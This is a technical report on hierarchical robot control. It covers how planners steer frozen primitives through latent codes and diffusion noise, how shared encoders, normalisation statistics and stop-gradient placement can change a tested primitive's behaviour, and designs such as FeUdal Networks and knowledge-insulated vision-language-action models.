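An engineer can read the range of a speed setting from a test report, but a latent code has no units. In *Residual Skill Policies*, Rana, Xu and colleagues (2022) compressed short pushing and grasping movements into vectors and trained a decoder to turn them back into actions. Random vectors from the distribution used in training often fell in regions that contained no skill. After freezing the decoder, they put a second learned function in front of it to direct the planner towards codes that suit the robot's current situation. This function makes irrelevant codes rarer but rules none out, so it does not act as a bound. Rana and colleagues wanted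 this because it leaves the planner in control of the whole skill space.

Other designs restrict the codes themselves. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) describes ASE, a framework that trains its low-level policy on codes from the surface of a sphere. The planner can output any vector, and the program rescales it onto the same sphere before passing it to the low-level policy.

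A sphere also suits codes drawn from a Gaussian distribution, because Gaussian vectors with many entries almost all have nearly the same length, close to √d for d independent entries. According to *LoRN* (2026), the length varies by about 13% for the 28 noise values of a small robot policy, and by only 0.1% for the 506,880 values of a large video-based one.

Limiting each entry separately is a poor way to keep a skill code similar to those used in training. If a code has 28 entries, each limited to between −1.5 and 1.5, its length can range from 0 at the centre of this box to 7.9 at the corners, while a typical training code has a length of about 5.3. The planner can therefore respect every limit and still send a code unlike any the primitive was trained on.

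### Steering a frozen policy through its noise

Robots increasingly use diffusion policies, which learn from demonstrations to turn random noise into an action through a series of denoising steps. If those steps add no further randomness, the starting noise and the observation together determine the action. The noise can then serve as z, even though nobody designed it as a control. In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) froze such policies and trained a small planner to choose the noise, a method they call diffusion steering via reinforcement learning (DSRL).

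DSRL treats the frozen policy as part of the environment. The planner outputs noise, the policy converts it into an action, and the robot receives a reward. The method never backpropagates through the denoising steps, which would be slow and unstable, and doesn't need access to the policy's weights. One version works as follows:

1. A value network learns from experience how good each action is.
2. The program draws random noise, runs the frozen policy to get an action, and trains another value network to predict that action's value directly from the noise.
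3. The planner learns to output noise to which this network assigns a high value.

The gradient in step 3 bypasses the frozen policy and passes through a network that has learned how the policy's actions translate into value, so a stop-gradient on the policy's output would not affect it. A simpler version, which Wagenmaker and colleagues used on real robots, learns the value of the noise directly from rewards. Blocking derivatives through a primitive therefore does not prevent a planner from searching the primitive's inputs, because the planner can learn which way to adjust them by trying inputs and observing the rewards.

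The results on real robot arms show how much behaviour a planner can change this way:

| Task | Frozen policy, random noise | Frozen policy, learned noise | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a bowl | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | about 40 episodes |
| Turn on a toaster | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 80 episodes |
| Put a spoon on a plate | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 65 episodes |

The cube task used a small policy trained on ten demonstrations. A standard reinforcement learning method that started from the same demonstrations never succeeded. The toaster and spoon tasks used π0, a general-purpose robot policy with 3.3 billion parameters. In a simulated task absent from π0's fine-tuning data, DSRL raised π0's success rate from about 20% to nearly 100%.

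Wagenmaker and colleagues measured success, so these experiments don't show whether the steered policies stayed within any safety limit. They argue that a policy trained on demonstrations produces only actions like those demonstrated, whatever noise it receives. But they also advise restricting each noise value, usually with a limit between ±1 and ±3 when the robot learns by practice, because the policy may behave unreliably on noise it rarely saw in training.

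Even familiar noise can undermine a test. Suppose one random draw in 1,000 makes the robot exceed its speed limit. A test with 100 random draws would miss the problem about nine times out of ten, but a planner rewarded for speed could learn to select that draw every time. The test result would then no longer apply, because it depended on the draw being rare. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) takes selection to an extreme by using one fixed noise vector everywhere to improve a frozen policy, with no additional network.

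That work also criticizes how DSRL handles large policies. π0 takes 50 sets of 32 noise values, one set for each future time step. To simplify learning, DSRL chooses 32 values and repeats them 50 times, but π0's training noise had no such repetition. Bounding the individual values or the length of the whole vector would not prevent this mismatch, because both can be typical even when the values repeat.

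Two later methods keep the noise closer to its original distribution. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) learns an adjustment to an ordinary noise sample, whereas DSRL in effect replaces the sample. *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (2026) adds a penalty that discourages codes outside the region where the frozen policy is reliable. *Beyond Noise Steering* (2026) instead gives the planner more control by letting it also alter the hidden values inside the frozen network, which a test that varied only the noise would not cover.

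### Backpropagating through the policy

Im, Kolobov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies*, do send the gradient through the policy. They use a policy that turns noise into actions in a single step, which makes backpropagation practical. The planner's loss is

L = −E[Q(s, π_θ(s, π_ψ(s)))]

where π_ψ chooses the code, π_θ turns it into an action, and Q estimates the action's value. The derivative of this loss updates only ψ. The low-level policy also keeps learning during the same run, but only from a separate loss for imitating demonstrations. No task gradient changes it, although a test carried out before the run would still be out of date afterwards.

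Without a bound, the planner made its codes longer and longer, which Im and colleagues call "norm explosion". Squashing each entry into the range from −2 to 2 left many codes stuck near the boundary, where the gradient shrinks, much as in the soccer experiment. Rescaling every code to lie on a sphere of radius √d, both in the planner and in the policy's training, worked best. On real robots, the method had the highest success rate on all four tasks, while a version of DSRL trained only on recorded data never succeeded in plugging in a light bulb. The sphere thus improved performance as well as keeping the policy's inputs similar to those in training, although Im and colleagues note that it may rule out behaviour far beyond the demonstrations.

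### New behaviour from familiar codes

A robot can behave in unfamiliar ways even when z stays within its training distribution. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen controller for a simulated humanoid. The controller turns a 256-entry code, which always lies on a sphere of radius 16, into targets for 29 joints. Its training included no object handling or interaction with obstacles.

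Their method starts from a change in the joints, Δu, and uses the Jacobian J to find a change in the code that would produce it:

Δz = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λ²I)⁻¹ Δu

The term λ² keeps Δz small where the controller barely responds. In the two-speed example, J is 2, so with λ = 1 a requested speed increase of 1 gives Δz = 2/5 = 0.4. For the humanoid, the program rescales the new code onto the sphere, tries many candidates in simulation, and runs the best one briefly before searching again.

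In all ten runs, the robot learned to carry a cube to a door and use it to press the handle and push the door open. It lifted a shutter and got through in seven of ten. When the same search algorithm varied the code directly, without the Jacobian, it succeeded in six runs with the door and none with the shutter. After Swaminathan and colleagues added retries and random variations in the physics, their method succeeded in all 30 runs across these two tasks and a hurdle task.

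Every code came from the sphere used in training, but the combination of code and situation was new, because the controller had never had a shutter resting on its hands. A certificate for z therefore has to specify the test conditions as well as the permitted values. These experiments relied on a simulator that the program could reset at will, and most successful searches took one to three minutes, so a robot could not run this search in real time. The search also cannot produce movements that the frozen controller is incapable of, a limitation shared by all methods that freeze the controller.

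Passing commands through the controller preserved its learned coordination, even though its behaviour was new. Swaminathan and colleagues compared their method with one that adds corrections directly to the joint targets. On the stages that both completed, steering through the code used about 40% less mechanical power, and the motors spent 6% of the time at their torque limit, compared with 20%.

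*Unleashing Humanoid Reaching Potential via Real-world-Ready Skill Space* (2025) also constrains the movement. Its planner chooses codes for a frozen decoder, and its reward combines task success with the general motion-quality terms used to train the skills. Reusing those terms made the motion more stable. They penalize poor movement whichever code causes it, but as with any penalty, the planner can still choose codes that produce poor movement if the gain in task reward is larger.

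### Joint training through a latent vector

*Helix* (2025), from the robotics company Figure, describes a model that controls a humanoid's upper body. The model has two levels, which were trained together and are connected by a latent vector. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters condenses the scene and the instruction into this vector seven to nine times a second. A network with 80 million parameters takes the vector and the camera images as input and outputs movements 200 times a second.

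Figure states that gradients are "backpropagated from S1 into S2 via the latent communication vector", where S1 is the fast network and S2 the slow one. Both networks learn to imitate about 500 hours of remotely operated robot movements, with no reward. They train together in a single stage on the same loss, so there is no earlier, separately tested version of S1 to protect.

This design gives the vector no fixed meaning. During training, S2 learns to output whatever vectors reduce S1's errors, and S1 learns to use them. Engineers can test the trained pair, but the test covers only the vectors that this S2 produces. If they later froze S1 and trained S2 on a new task, the gradient could push the vector outside that set, just as it pushed z from 1 to 1.4.

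Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (2026) adds a third level beneath the other two, a 10-million-parameter controller that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. Figure trained it entirely in simulation. It receives target joint positions instead of a learned code, so an engineer can limit its input in physical units. Figure does not say whether gradients pass between the levels in the new model.

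## Shared encoders

A planner and its primitives often read the same camera images, so many designs give them one encoder. Sharing it saves computation but lets the planner's loss affect the primitives. The loss changes the encoder's weights and therefore its features, so a primitive acts differently on the same observation. Freezing the primitive's own weights or clipping its inputs from the planner does not prevent this.

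### One feature with two readers

Suppose the encoder has a single weight w and computes a feature h = w·s from an observation s. The fast primitive outputs a speed of 2h. With s = 1 and w = 1, the speed is 2, which is the certified limit.

The planner reads the same feature through a value head, a small output layer that predicts future reward. The head has a weight u = 1, so it predicts u·h = 1, but its training target is 3. With a loss of ½(uh − 3)², one step at a learning rate of 0.1 gives

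dL/dw = (uh − 3) · u · s = (1 − 3) × 1 × 1 = −2

w ← 1 − 0.1 × (−2) = 1.2

The speed is now 2.4, although the target of 3 was an amount of reward unrelated to speed. The robot did not have to run the fast primitive for its speed to change. If training continues and updates both u and w, each approaches √3 and the speed rises to about 3.46.

If the value head takes sg(h) as input instead, the gradient for w is zero and the speed stays at 2. The gradient for u is still −2, so the head still learns, and its prediction matches the target at u = 3. The stop-gradient doesn't reduce the head's final accuracy here because h already contains the information required for the prediction. In a real encoder, the features may omit something relevant only to the planner, such as an object that doesn't affect the primitive, and no value of u can recover it.

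For small steps, the change in a primitive's action a is approximately

Δa ≈ −η · (∂a/∂h) · (∂h/∂w)(∂h/∂w)ᵀ · (∂L/∂h)

where η is the learning rate. In the example this is −0.1 × 2 × 1 × (−2) = 0.4. The product is small when the planner's error mainly adjusts features that the primitive ignores. But most weights in a deep encoder influence many features at once, so a designer can't count on that.

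### Actors, critics and who trains the encoder

Much of the evidence on shared encoders comes from agents with an actor, which outputs actions, and a critic, which estimates their value. This setup resembles a planner and a primitive that share an encoder, since a loss meant for one network changes the other's input.

Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, trained agents whose actor and critic shared an image encoder on six simulated control tasks. The encoder held more than 90% of the agent's parameters. Training was unstable when the actor's loss, the critic's loss and an image-reconstruction loss all updated the encoder. They traced the instability to random noise in the encoder's features and to the actor's gradient. Blocking that gradient improved performance considerably. They report this improvement as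 learning curves over ten runs per task, without a summary number.

The reason lies in how the actor learns. Its loss is essentially −Q(h, a(h)), where Q is the critic's estimate, so the features enter twice:

dL/dw = −(∂Q/∂h + ∂Q/∂a · ∂a/∂h) · ∂h/∂w

The second term in the brackets changes the features so that they lead to better actions. The first changes them so that the critic's estimate rises even if the action stays the same. As Yarats and colleagues explain, updating the encoder with the actor's loss also alters the value function inside that loss. Their method, SAC+AE, removes both terms. For agents with memory, *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) proposes removing only the first term by holding the critic's parameters fixed in the actor's loss.

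In SAC+AE the critic still trains the encoder, and the critic's values contain the task information that the actor needs. But blocking the actor's gradients slowed the encoder's learning. To compensate, Yarats and colleagues took the slow-moving copy of the critic that supplies training targets and updated its encoder toward the current one five times faster than its other layers.

*Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020) also stops the actor's gradient before it reaches the shared encoder, as does *RAPID* (2025), a method for flying drones by camera. In SAC+AE and *RAPID*, the critic's loss and the reconstruction loss still change the layers that feed the actor. If the actor were a primitive that had been tested and certified, its certification would no longer be valid after the first critic update.

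Designers disagree about which loss should train a shared encoder. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) reports, in contrast to SAC+AE, that sharing a transformer between actor and critic hurt performance unless the critic's gradient was blocked so that only the actor's loss trained the transformer. Both results fit the explanation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an actor needs features for choosing actions and a critic needs features for predicting returns, so whichever loss dominates can spoil the features for the other network. The choice is simpler for a primitive that has already been tested, because any loss that changes the encoder after the test is a problem.

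Losses unrelated to the task can also change a policy's behaviour through a shared encoder. In *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the policy's gradient stops at the encoder, which learns only from a contrastive loss that compares related observations. No task gradient leaks into the features, but they still change throughout training, which changes the behaviour of any policy that takes them as input.

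### A prediction head that damaged a robot policy

Vision-language-action (VLA) models are robot policies built on a pretrained vision-language model, called the backbone. In many of them, a smaller network called the action expert reads the backbone's features and outputs movements. In *Wiring Matters*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended such a model with a head that predicts where the gripper will next touch something. They generated the labels for this head by replaying demonstrations in a simulator, which records every contact.

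They tested the policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for one robot arm. It has four suites of ten tasks, which vary the objects, their layout or the goal, or require long sequences of actions. The table gives success rates in percent, from 500 trials per suite:

| Version | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added head | 98.0 | 98.6 | 90.6 | 85.2 | 93.1 |
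| Head, gradient reaches backbone | 100.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 88.0 | 85.5 |
| Head, stop-gradient, best connection | 98.8 | 98.4 | 96.2 | 91.4 | 96.2 |

Without the stop-gradient, success fell by 28.6 points on Goal and 6.6 on Spatial, but rose slightly on Object and Long. An and colleagues conclude that the head's gradient damaged the backbone's ability to connect an instruction to the right object. The damaged policy had a perfect score on Object, so a test that used only that suite would have missed the problem. An experiment on a different policy supports their interpretation of the drop on Goal, where the same scene can serve several goals. When Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction altogether in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, success fell from 95.8% to 9.2% on Goal and by at most 11.2 points on the other suites.

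The size of the effect is uncertain because An and colleagues trained each version once, and the run without a stop-gradient used a preliminary configuration of their system. In another early experiment, success on Goal fell from 94% to below 32%, so at least the direction of the effect appeared more than once.

With the stop-gradient in place, the head can influence the policy only through a learned connection. If v is a visual feature that the action expert reads and r is a feature from inside the head, the best version replaces v with

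v′ = v + W·r

where W is a trained matrix. Starting W at random values gave an average of 96.2%, compared with 93.6% when it started at zero. A second design, which joined v and r and passed them through one matrix, gave 95.8% and 93.8%. The starting values therefore mattered more than the form of the connection.

To test whether the finished policies used the head, An and colleagues replaced r with zeros at run time. In the joined design with a zero start, this made almost no difference, as success went from 94.8% to 95.6% on Goal and from 82.6% to 83.2% on Long. Yet this policy had beaten the one without a head by 4.2 points on Goal, so they infer that the head helped only by changing how the policy trained. In a preliminary run with a random start, zeroing r lowered success on Goal by 28 points, because the policy had learned to depend on it.

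The policy's average fell from 94.0% to 88.3% when it received the true contact map directly, as an extra image. This result also comes from a preliminary configuration.

The stop-gradient blocked only the head's loss. The loss for imitating actions still updated the backbone, the action expert and W in every version. Other researchers have tried blocking the action expert's loss from the backbone as well.

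### When the extra gradient helps

A gradient from a second loss can also improve a policy. The closest case to a planner with a shared encoder is *VLA-OS* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which attached planning heads to a backbone that also served an action network. The heads learned to produce plans as text, marked locations in the image or pictures of a future scene. In one version, the heads only supplied losses during training, and the robot ran without them. Success on LIBERO's Long suite was 66.0% after training without the heads and between 66.7% and 73.3% after training with them, depending on the kinds of plan. The action network never received a plan, so the planning losses must have changed its behaviour through the shared backbone.

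Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Forward Dynamics Models*, found that a stop-gradient can reduce performance. Their policies have a branch that predicts future images from the action expert's internal features, and the robot skips this branch when it acts. In tests on five tasks with a real two-armed robot, blocking the branch's gradient at those features lowered average success from 96% to 89% for a policy built on a vision-language model, and from 83% to 78% for one built on a video model. Each average comes from 100 trials, so the smaller gap could easily be chance.

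Ma and colleagues also compared the directions of the gradients from image prediction and action imitation. After some early fluctuation, their cosine similarity was mostly positive, meaning that a small step that reduced one loss tended to reduce the other. Conflicting gradients would explain the opposite result in *Wiring Matters*, although the two studies also differ in what the added network predicts and where its gradient enters the policy.

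### Blocking, separating or freezing

A stop-gradient on the features where they enter the planner needs no extra memory. However, the planner has to use features shaped by other losses, and the stop-gradient protects the primitive only from the planner's gradients. Any prediction head added later needs its own stop-gradient.

Separate encoders remove the shared weights. Two encoders of the same size need twice the memory of one, but they may make better use of it. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 16 video games. With PPO, an agent with separate actor and critic encoders outperformed a shared one with four times as many parameters. After separation, the actor's features held 20% less information about which level the agent was in, and the critic's held 35% more. An actor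 that can recognize individual levels may memorize them instead of learning a general strategy.

The extra memory is negligible when the primitive is small. The low-level policy in *HERAKLES* (2025) has its own image encoder and about 2 million parameters in total, 0.03% as many as the language model that plans for it. The overhead is more noticeable with larger networks. Gao and colleagues also built a version with separate networks for planning and acting and no gradient between them. It scored between 63.5% and 74.2% on the Long suite, about the same as the shared version, but was slower to train and run.

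Separate encoders can still affect each other through the training data. Garcin and colleagues found that changing the critic's training objective altered the information in the actor's features, even though the two networks shared no weights and had separate optimizers. The critic's estimates guide the actor's learning, which changes the agent's behavior and therefore the observations it collects. A planner can affect a primitive in the same way if the primitive is still training. If the primitive's weights and encoder are frozen, the planner can change only the situations in which the primitive acts.

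Freezing the encoder can greatly reduce a policy's success rate. Chen and colleagues trained a small robot policy on top of DINOv2, an encoder pretrained on general images. Average success on LIBERO was 97.0% when they trained the encoder with the policy and 77.2% when they froze it. The frozen encoder did no better than one of the same design trained with the policy from random weights, which reached 78.1%.

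LIBERO's test scenes resemble its training scenes, which favours an encoder tuned to them. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) tested agents on scenes that looked different. A PPO agent with a learned encoder succeeded in 52% of attempts at the first level of change and 29% at the second, while one with frozen DINOv2 features succeeded in 72% and 65%. Two other frozen encoders reached at most 47% and 35% at the first level, so the benefit of freezing an encoder depends on how it was pretrained.

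One compromise is to make only small updates to the encoder. *Latent RL Priors for Data-Efficient Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) kept the network that produces actions frozen while adapting the image encoder. Small encoder updates raised success, but larger ones lowered it, especially when only 500 demonstrations were available. These results also confirm, in a real system, that changing the encoder alone can improve or worsen the performance of a frozen action network.

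Chen and colleagues measured the 20-point loss with an encoder that never adapted to the robot's tasks. To protect a primitive, an engineer can train it together with the encoder, test them, and then freeze both, so the primitive keeps the accuracy it had in the test. The planner can then train its own copy of the encoder. In the example, the planner's copy of w moves to 1.2 while the primitive's copy stays at 1 and the speed stays at 2. Using two encoders takes more memory, and each image must be processed twice.

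### Normalisation statistics

Features can also change without any gradient. Many networks rescale their inputs or features with a running mean μ and a running variance σ², which the program updates from each new batch of data. Suppose the encoder in the example computes

h = w · (s − μ) / σ

with μ = 0, σ² = 1 and w frozen at 1. The planner then trains on a new task whose observations have the same mean but a variance of only 0.25. If each update keeps 90% of the old variance and takes 10% from the new batch, the first one gives

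σ² ← 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925

For the same observation, s = 1, the speed rises from 2 to 2.08. As σ² approaches 0.25, the speed approaches 4.

Neither a stop-gradient nor removing w from the optimizer prevents this, because the program updates the statistics during the forward pass. The engineer has to switch off those updates, usually by putting the normalisation layers into evaluation mode, and store μ and σ² with the primitive's weights. Layer normalisation, which Yarats and colleagues used in their encoder, avoids the problem by calculating the mean and variance from each input separately, but it made learning worse in *RAPID*.

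## Where a stop-gradient cuts, and what it leaves open

In earlier examples, the same operation, placed differently, shielded an encoder from a value head and, in the straight-through estimator, helped the task gradient reach the planner. A stop-gradient blocks derivatives from reaching whatever produced its input, while everything between it and the loss continues to train. An engineer who wants to protect a primitive therefore has to know whether the primitive comes before the stop-gradient or between it and the loss.

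### One speed, three placements

As defined earlier, sg(x) returns x unchanged but has a derivative of zero. No ordinary function does both, because a function whose derivative is zero everywhere is a constant. A stop-gradient is instead an instruction to the program that computes derivatives. At x = 3, x · sg(x) equals 9, but the program computes its derivative as 3 rather than 6, because it treats sg(x) as a fixed number.

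Moving the stop-gradient does not change the forward pass, so the robot's speed and the loss stay the same. A misplaced stop-gradient therefore produces no error message, and its effect appears only once the weights change.

In the soft-mixing example, the speed was v = Σ y_k θ_k, with planner weights of (0.4, 0.6) and primitives of 1 and 2. The speed was 1.6 and the output error was −2.4. The table shows the gradients for each placement, and the fast primitive's speed after one step with a learning rate of 0.1:

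| Expression for v | Speed | Gradients for (θ1, θ2) | Logit gradients | Fast primitive after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Σ y_k θ_k | 1.6 | (−0.96, −1.44) | (0.576, −0.576) | 2.144 |
| Σ sg(y_k) θ_k | 1.6 | (−0.96, −1.44) | (0, 0) | 2.144 |
| Σ y_k sg(θ_k) | 1.6 | (0, 0) | (0.576, −0.576) | 2 |
| sg(Σ y_k θ_k) | 1.6 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 |

Detaching the planner's output, y, stops gradients from reaching the planner but not the primitives. A cut where the planner passes y to the primitives seems to separate the two levels, but derivatives start at the loss and reach the primitives before the cut. With sg(y), the primitives also take on the whole correction, because the planner can no longer change to reduce the loss. If training continues, the fast primitive ends up at about 4.77, as in the earlier example of a mismatch between training and deployment.

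With sg(θ), the primitives' speeds stay at 1 and 2 while the planner learns to prefer the faster one, so the resulting speed approaches 2 but never exceeds it. With sg(v), this loss doesn't update any parameters.

In score-function training, the stop-gradient has to go on the log-probability of the primitive's action, log π_θ(a | s, z). This removes the primitives' sum from the gradient that Li and colleagues derived and leaves the planner's sum intact. Detaching the sampled action instead has no effect, because the method already treats it as fixed.

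sg(θ) blocks gradients only to the primitives' weights θ. Suppose each primitive multiplies its weight by a shared feature h = w·s, with w and s both equal to 1, so that v = Σ y_k sg(θ_k) h. The speed is still 1.6, but the gradient for w is −2.4 × 1.6 = −3.84. One step raises w to 1.384 and the fast primitive's speed to 2.77. Detaching each primitive's output, sg(θ_k h), blocks this gradient too, and the planner still learns through y_k.

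That solution suits a planner that selects or weights finished outputs. If the planner sets a parameter instead, as in v = 2z, detaching the output also cuts off the planner, whose only route to the loss runs through the primitive. The programmer then has to detach everything the primitive depends on except that parameter:

a = π_sg(θ)(sg(f), sg(e), c)

where f is the features, e the skill's embedding and c the parameter. Unlike freezing, this affects only the loss that contains the expression, so any other loss can still train θ, f and e.

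### FeUdal Networks: a cut that protects the planner

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, used the placement that leaves the low level exposed, and did so deliberately. Their agent, FuN, learned to play video games. Its planner, the Manager, set goals for a single low-level policy, the Worker, which chose an action at every step:

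1. A shared network turned the screen into features.
2. The Manager computed its own state s from these features and output a goal g, a vector of length 1 giving the direction in which s should move over the next ten steps.
3. A linear map φ turned the sum of the recent goals into a vector w of 16 numbers.
4. The Worker output a table U with 16 numbers for each possible action, and the action probabilities were softmax(U·w).

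The map φ had no constant term, so the Worker could not learn to replace the goals with a fixed input.

The whole network was differentiable, so ordinary training could have sent the Worker's gradient back through φ to the Manager. Vezhnevets and colleagues blocked it so that each goal would keep its meaning as a direction. If the goals had been trained through the Worker, they would have become "just internal latent variables of the model". In this report's notation, the Worker received φ(Σ sg(g)), which corresponds to the sg(y) row of the table.

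The table also shows the drawback of that placement, which is that the planner stops learning. The Manager therefore needed its own update rule:

∇g_t = A_t · ∇_ψ cos(sg(s_{t+c} − s_t), g_t)

Here c is ten steps, ψ is the Manager's weights, and A_t is the advantage, the amount by which the return exceeded the Manager's estimate. The cosine measures how closely the goal matched the direction the state moved in. If the return was higher than estimated, the update turns the goal towards that direction; otherwise, it turns the goal away from it.

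If the goal is (1, 0) and the state moves in the direction (0.6, 0.8), the cosine between them is 0.6. With an advantage of 1 and a step of 0.1 applied directly to the goal, the goal becomes (1, 0.08) before rescaling, and the cosine rises to 0.66. With an advantage of −1, the cosine falls from 0.6 to 0.53. Neither calculation uses the Worker's actions.

The rule is a score-function gradient if the state's direction of movement follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell curve for directions, centred on the goal. The logarithm of that distribution is the cosine plus a constant. FuN rewarded the Worker for moving the state in the goal's direction, so this assumption became more accurate as the Worker improved.

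The stop-gradient inside the cosine has a different purpose. The Manager computes s as well as g, so without the stop-gradient it could raise the cosine by changing how it represents the game instead of choosing better goals.

The task gradient still had several routes on the Worker's side of the cut. The Worker maximized the task return plus α times its return for following goals, so the task gradient reached its weights directly. It also reached φ, which learned from the gradients of the Worker's actions. Changing φ changes how the Worker responds to the same goal, even if U stays the same. For example, multiplying φ by 1.1 makes the action probabilities more extreme. The shared image network was another possible route, of the kind described in the previous section.

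### What withholding the task reward costs

Vezhnevets and colleagues tested several variants of FuN on Atari games. In one, the Worker's gradients trained the goals and the Worker received no reward for following them. This variant performed much worse than the full system, but the result does not separate the effect of the gradient from that of the missing reward. Variants that used absolute target states instead of directions, or trained the Manager with an ordinary policy gradient, also performed much worse.

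In another version, the Worker received only the goal-following reward, as Dayan and Hinton had recommended in 1993. This version beat the other altered versions but not the full system, so Vezhnevets and colleagues concluded that the Worker benefits from also receiving the task reward. They report the comparison as learning curves, without a summary number. The best balance between the two rewards varied by game. On Gravitar and Amidar, scores rose as goal-following was given more weight, while a lower weight worked better on some other games.

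Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, saw FuN's reliance on the task reward as a weakness, because it is unclear what the planner contributes if the low-level policy needs that reward. They also wrote that FuN had shown no clear benefit over an agent without a hierarchy. That seems too harsh, since FuN scored about seven times as much as the agents it was compared with on Frostbite, although the simpler agent scored higher on Seaquest, Breakout and Alien.

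Their own agent, Director, gave its Worker no task reward. Its Manager chose a goal every eight steps, and the Worker's reward measured how closely the features of a learned world model matched that goal. In four mazes where a simulated quadruped received a reward only at the destination, Director learned to reach it every time. DreamerV2, a comparable agent without a hierarchy, succeeded only in the smallest maze.

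On standard benchmarks, which seldom require long plans, Director learned many tasks but did not fully match DreamerV2. Hafner and colleagues closed the gap by adding the task reward to the Worker's objective at half the weight of the goal reward. Across 55 Atari games, this version had a higher median score than DreamerV2. Hafner and colleagues suggest that the task reward lets the Worker learn details too fine for the Manager to specify. Withholding it from the Worker reduced performance less than they had expected. The maze results do not measure this effect, because they compare Director with an agent that has no hierarchy.

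Director's Worker did not receive the task reward, but the task still influenced it. The world model learned to predict rewards as well as images, so the task affected the features used as the Worker's input and to represent the Manager's goals. Hafner and colleagues blocked another path by stopping gradients from the network that compresses these features into goal codes from reaching the world model. But all the parts trained together throughout, so there was never a fixed Worker to test.

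Director's training losses also contain stop-gradients that do nothing to protect the Worker. Its value network v learned from the loss

L = ½(v(s) − sg(V))²

where V is a target computed from predicted rewards and later values of v. Without the stop-gradient, the network could reduce the error by moving the target towards its prediction. The policy loss contains log π(a | s) · sg(V − v(s)), which keeps the policy's gradient out of the value network but leaves the policy itself open to training. An engineer therefore cannot tell that a primitive is safe from seeing a stop-gradient in its loss.

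### Stop-gradients inside attention

In a vision-language-action model, the action expert may read the backbone's features at every layer, so a single stop-gradient at the end of the backbone would not block all of the expert's gradients. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses stop-gradients inside each attention layer to keep a newly added expert, which starts with random weights, from damaging what the backbone has already learned.

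The backbone learns to predict robot actions as discrete tokens and also trains on general images and text. The expert learns to produce continuous actions by flow matching, which turns random noise into an action in a few steps. The two networks interact only through attention.

Each token in an attention layer has a query, a key and a value. The program compares a token's query with the available keys, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and adds up the values in those proportions. Write b for the backbone's tokens and a for the expert's. For the expert, the calculation is

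(P_ab, P_aa) = softmax(Q_a · sg(K_b)ᵀ, Q_a · K_aᵀ)

E_a = P_ab · sg(V_b) + P_aa · V_a

where Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, P_ab is the attention that the expert pays to the backbone, and E_a is the expert's output. The backbone's calculation has no terms from the expert, because a mask prevents its tokens from attending to the expert's:

P_bb = softmax(Q_b · K_bᵀ)

E_b = P_bb · V_b

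The backbone's keys and values both need a stop-gradient. Suppose an expert token with a query of 1 attends to itself, with a key and value of 0, and to one backbone token, whose key and value both equal a backbone weight of 1. The backbone token gets 73% of the attention, so the output is 0.73. The derivative of the output with respect to the backbone weight is 0.73 through the value and 0.20 through the key, so detaching only the value would let through about a fifth of the gradient. Detaching both keeps the output at 0.73 and makes the derivative zero.

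The blocked gradient is exactly zero at every layer. In the last layer, the expert's output depends on the backbone only through K_b and V_b, and neither passes a derivative back. The remaining derivatives lead to the expert's own features in the layer below, where the same is true. Following them down to the first layer, the flow-matching loss never reaches a backbone weight. Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026), in *FineART*, who use the same method, write the result as

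∇L_flow = 0 for all backbone weights.

The mask separately prevents the backbone's tokens from attending to the expert's. Without it, the expert would influence the backbone's outputs in the forward pass, and the token-prediction loss would reach the expert's weights. With both the mask and the stop-gradients, the two losses train separate sets of weights, so Driess and colleagues could give both losses a weight of 1 without having to balance their effects on the backbone.

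Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LabVLA*, needed only one cut for their laboratory robot policy, because its action expert reads the backbone's output features:

action prediction = expert(noisy action, robot state, Π(sg(H)))

Here H is the backbone's output and Π is a linear map that changes its size. Π comes after the stop-gradient, so the flow-matching loss still trains it, just as the Worker's gradients trained φ in FuN.

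Both designs protect the backbone from the expert. If the expert is a primitive that engineers have already tested, this is the same placement as sg(y), and the action loss can change every weight in the expert. The token losses also keep updating the backbone, which changes the keys and values that the expert reads. "Insulation" in this sense preserves the backbone's knowledge but gives no assurance about the actions.

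The backbone also needs a learning signal of its own, as FuN's Manager did. Driess and colleagues consider the cut sensible only if the backbone also learns to predict actions directly. Otherwise it would have no training signal for representing what the expert needs to control a robot.

### Gradient routing: a different cut for each data point

The designs above apply the same cut to every example. Gradient routing lets the program choose the cut according to the data. In the general form that Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, every connection in the computation graph has a weight m for each data point, and backpropagation multiplies by it:

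D(x) = Σ_u m(x→u) · D(u) · ∂u/∂x

D(x) is the modified derivative of the loss with respect to x, and the sum covers every node u that takes x as input. A weight of 1 gives ordinary backpropagation and a weight of 0 gives a stop-gradient. The program can apply a weight to a value with one line of code:

x ← m · x + (1 − m) · sg(x)

The value of x stays the same for any m, while its derivative is multiplied by m.

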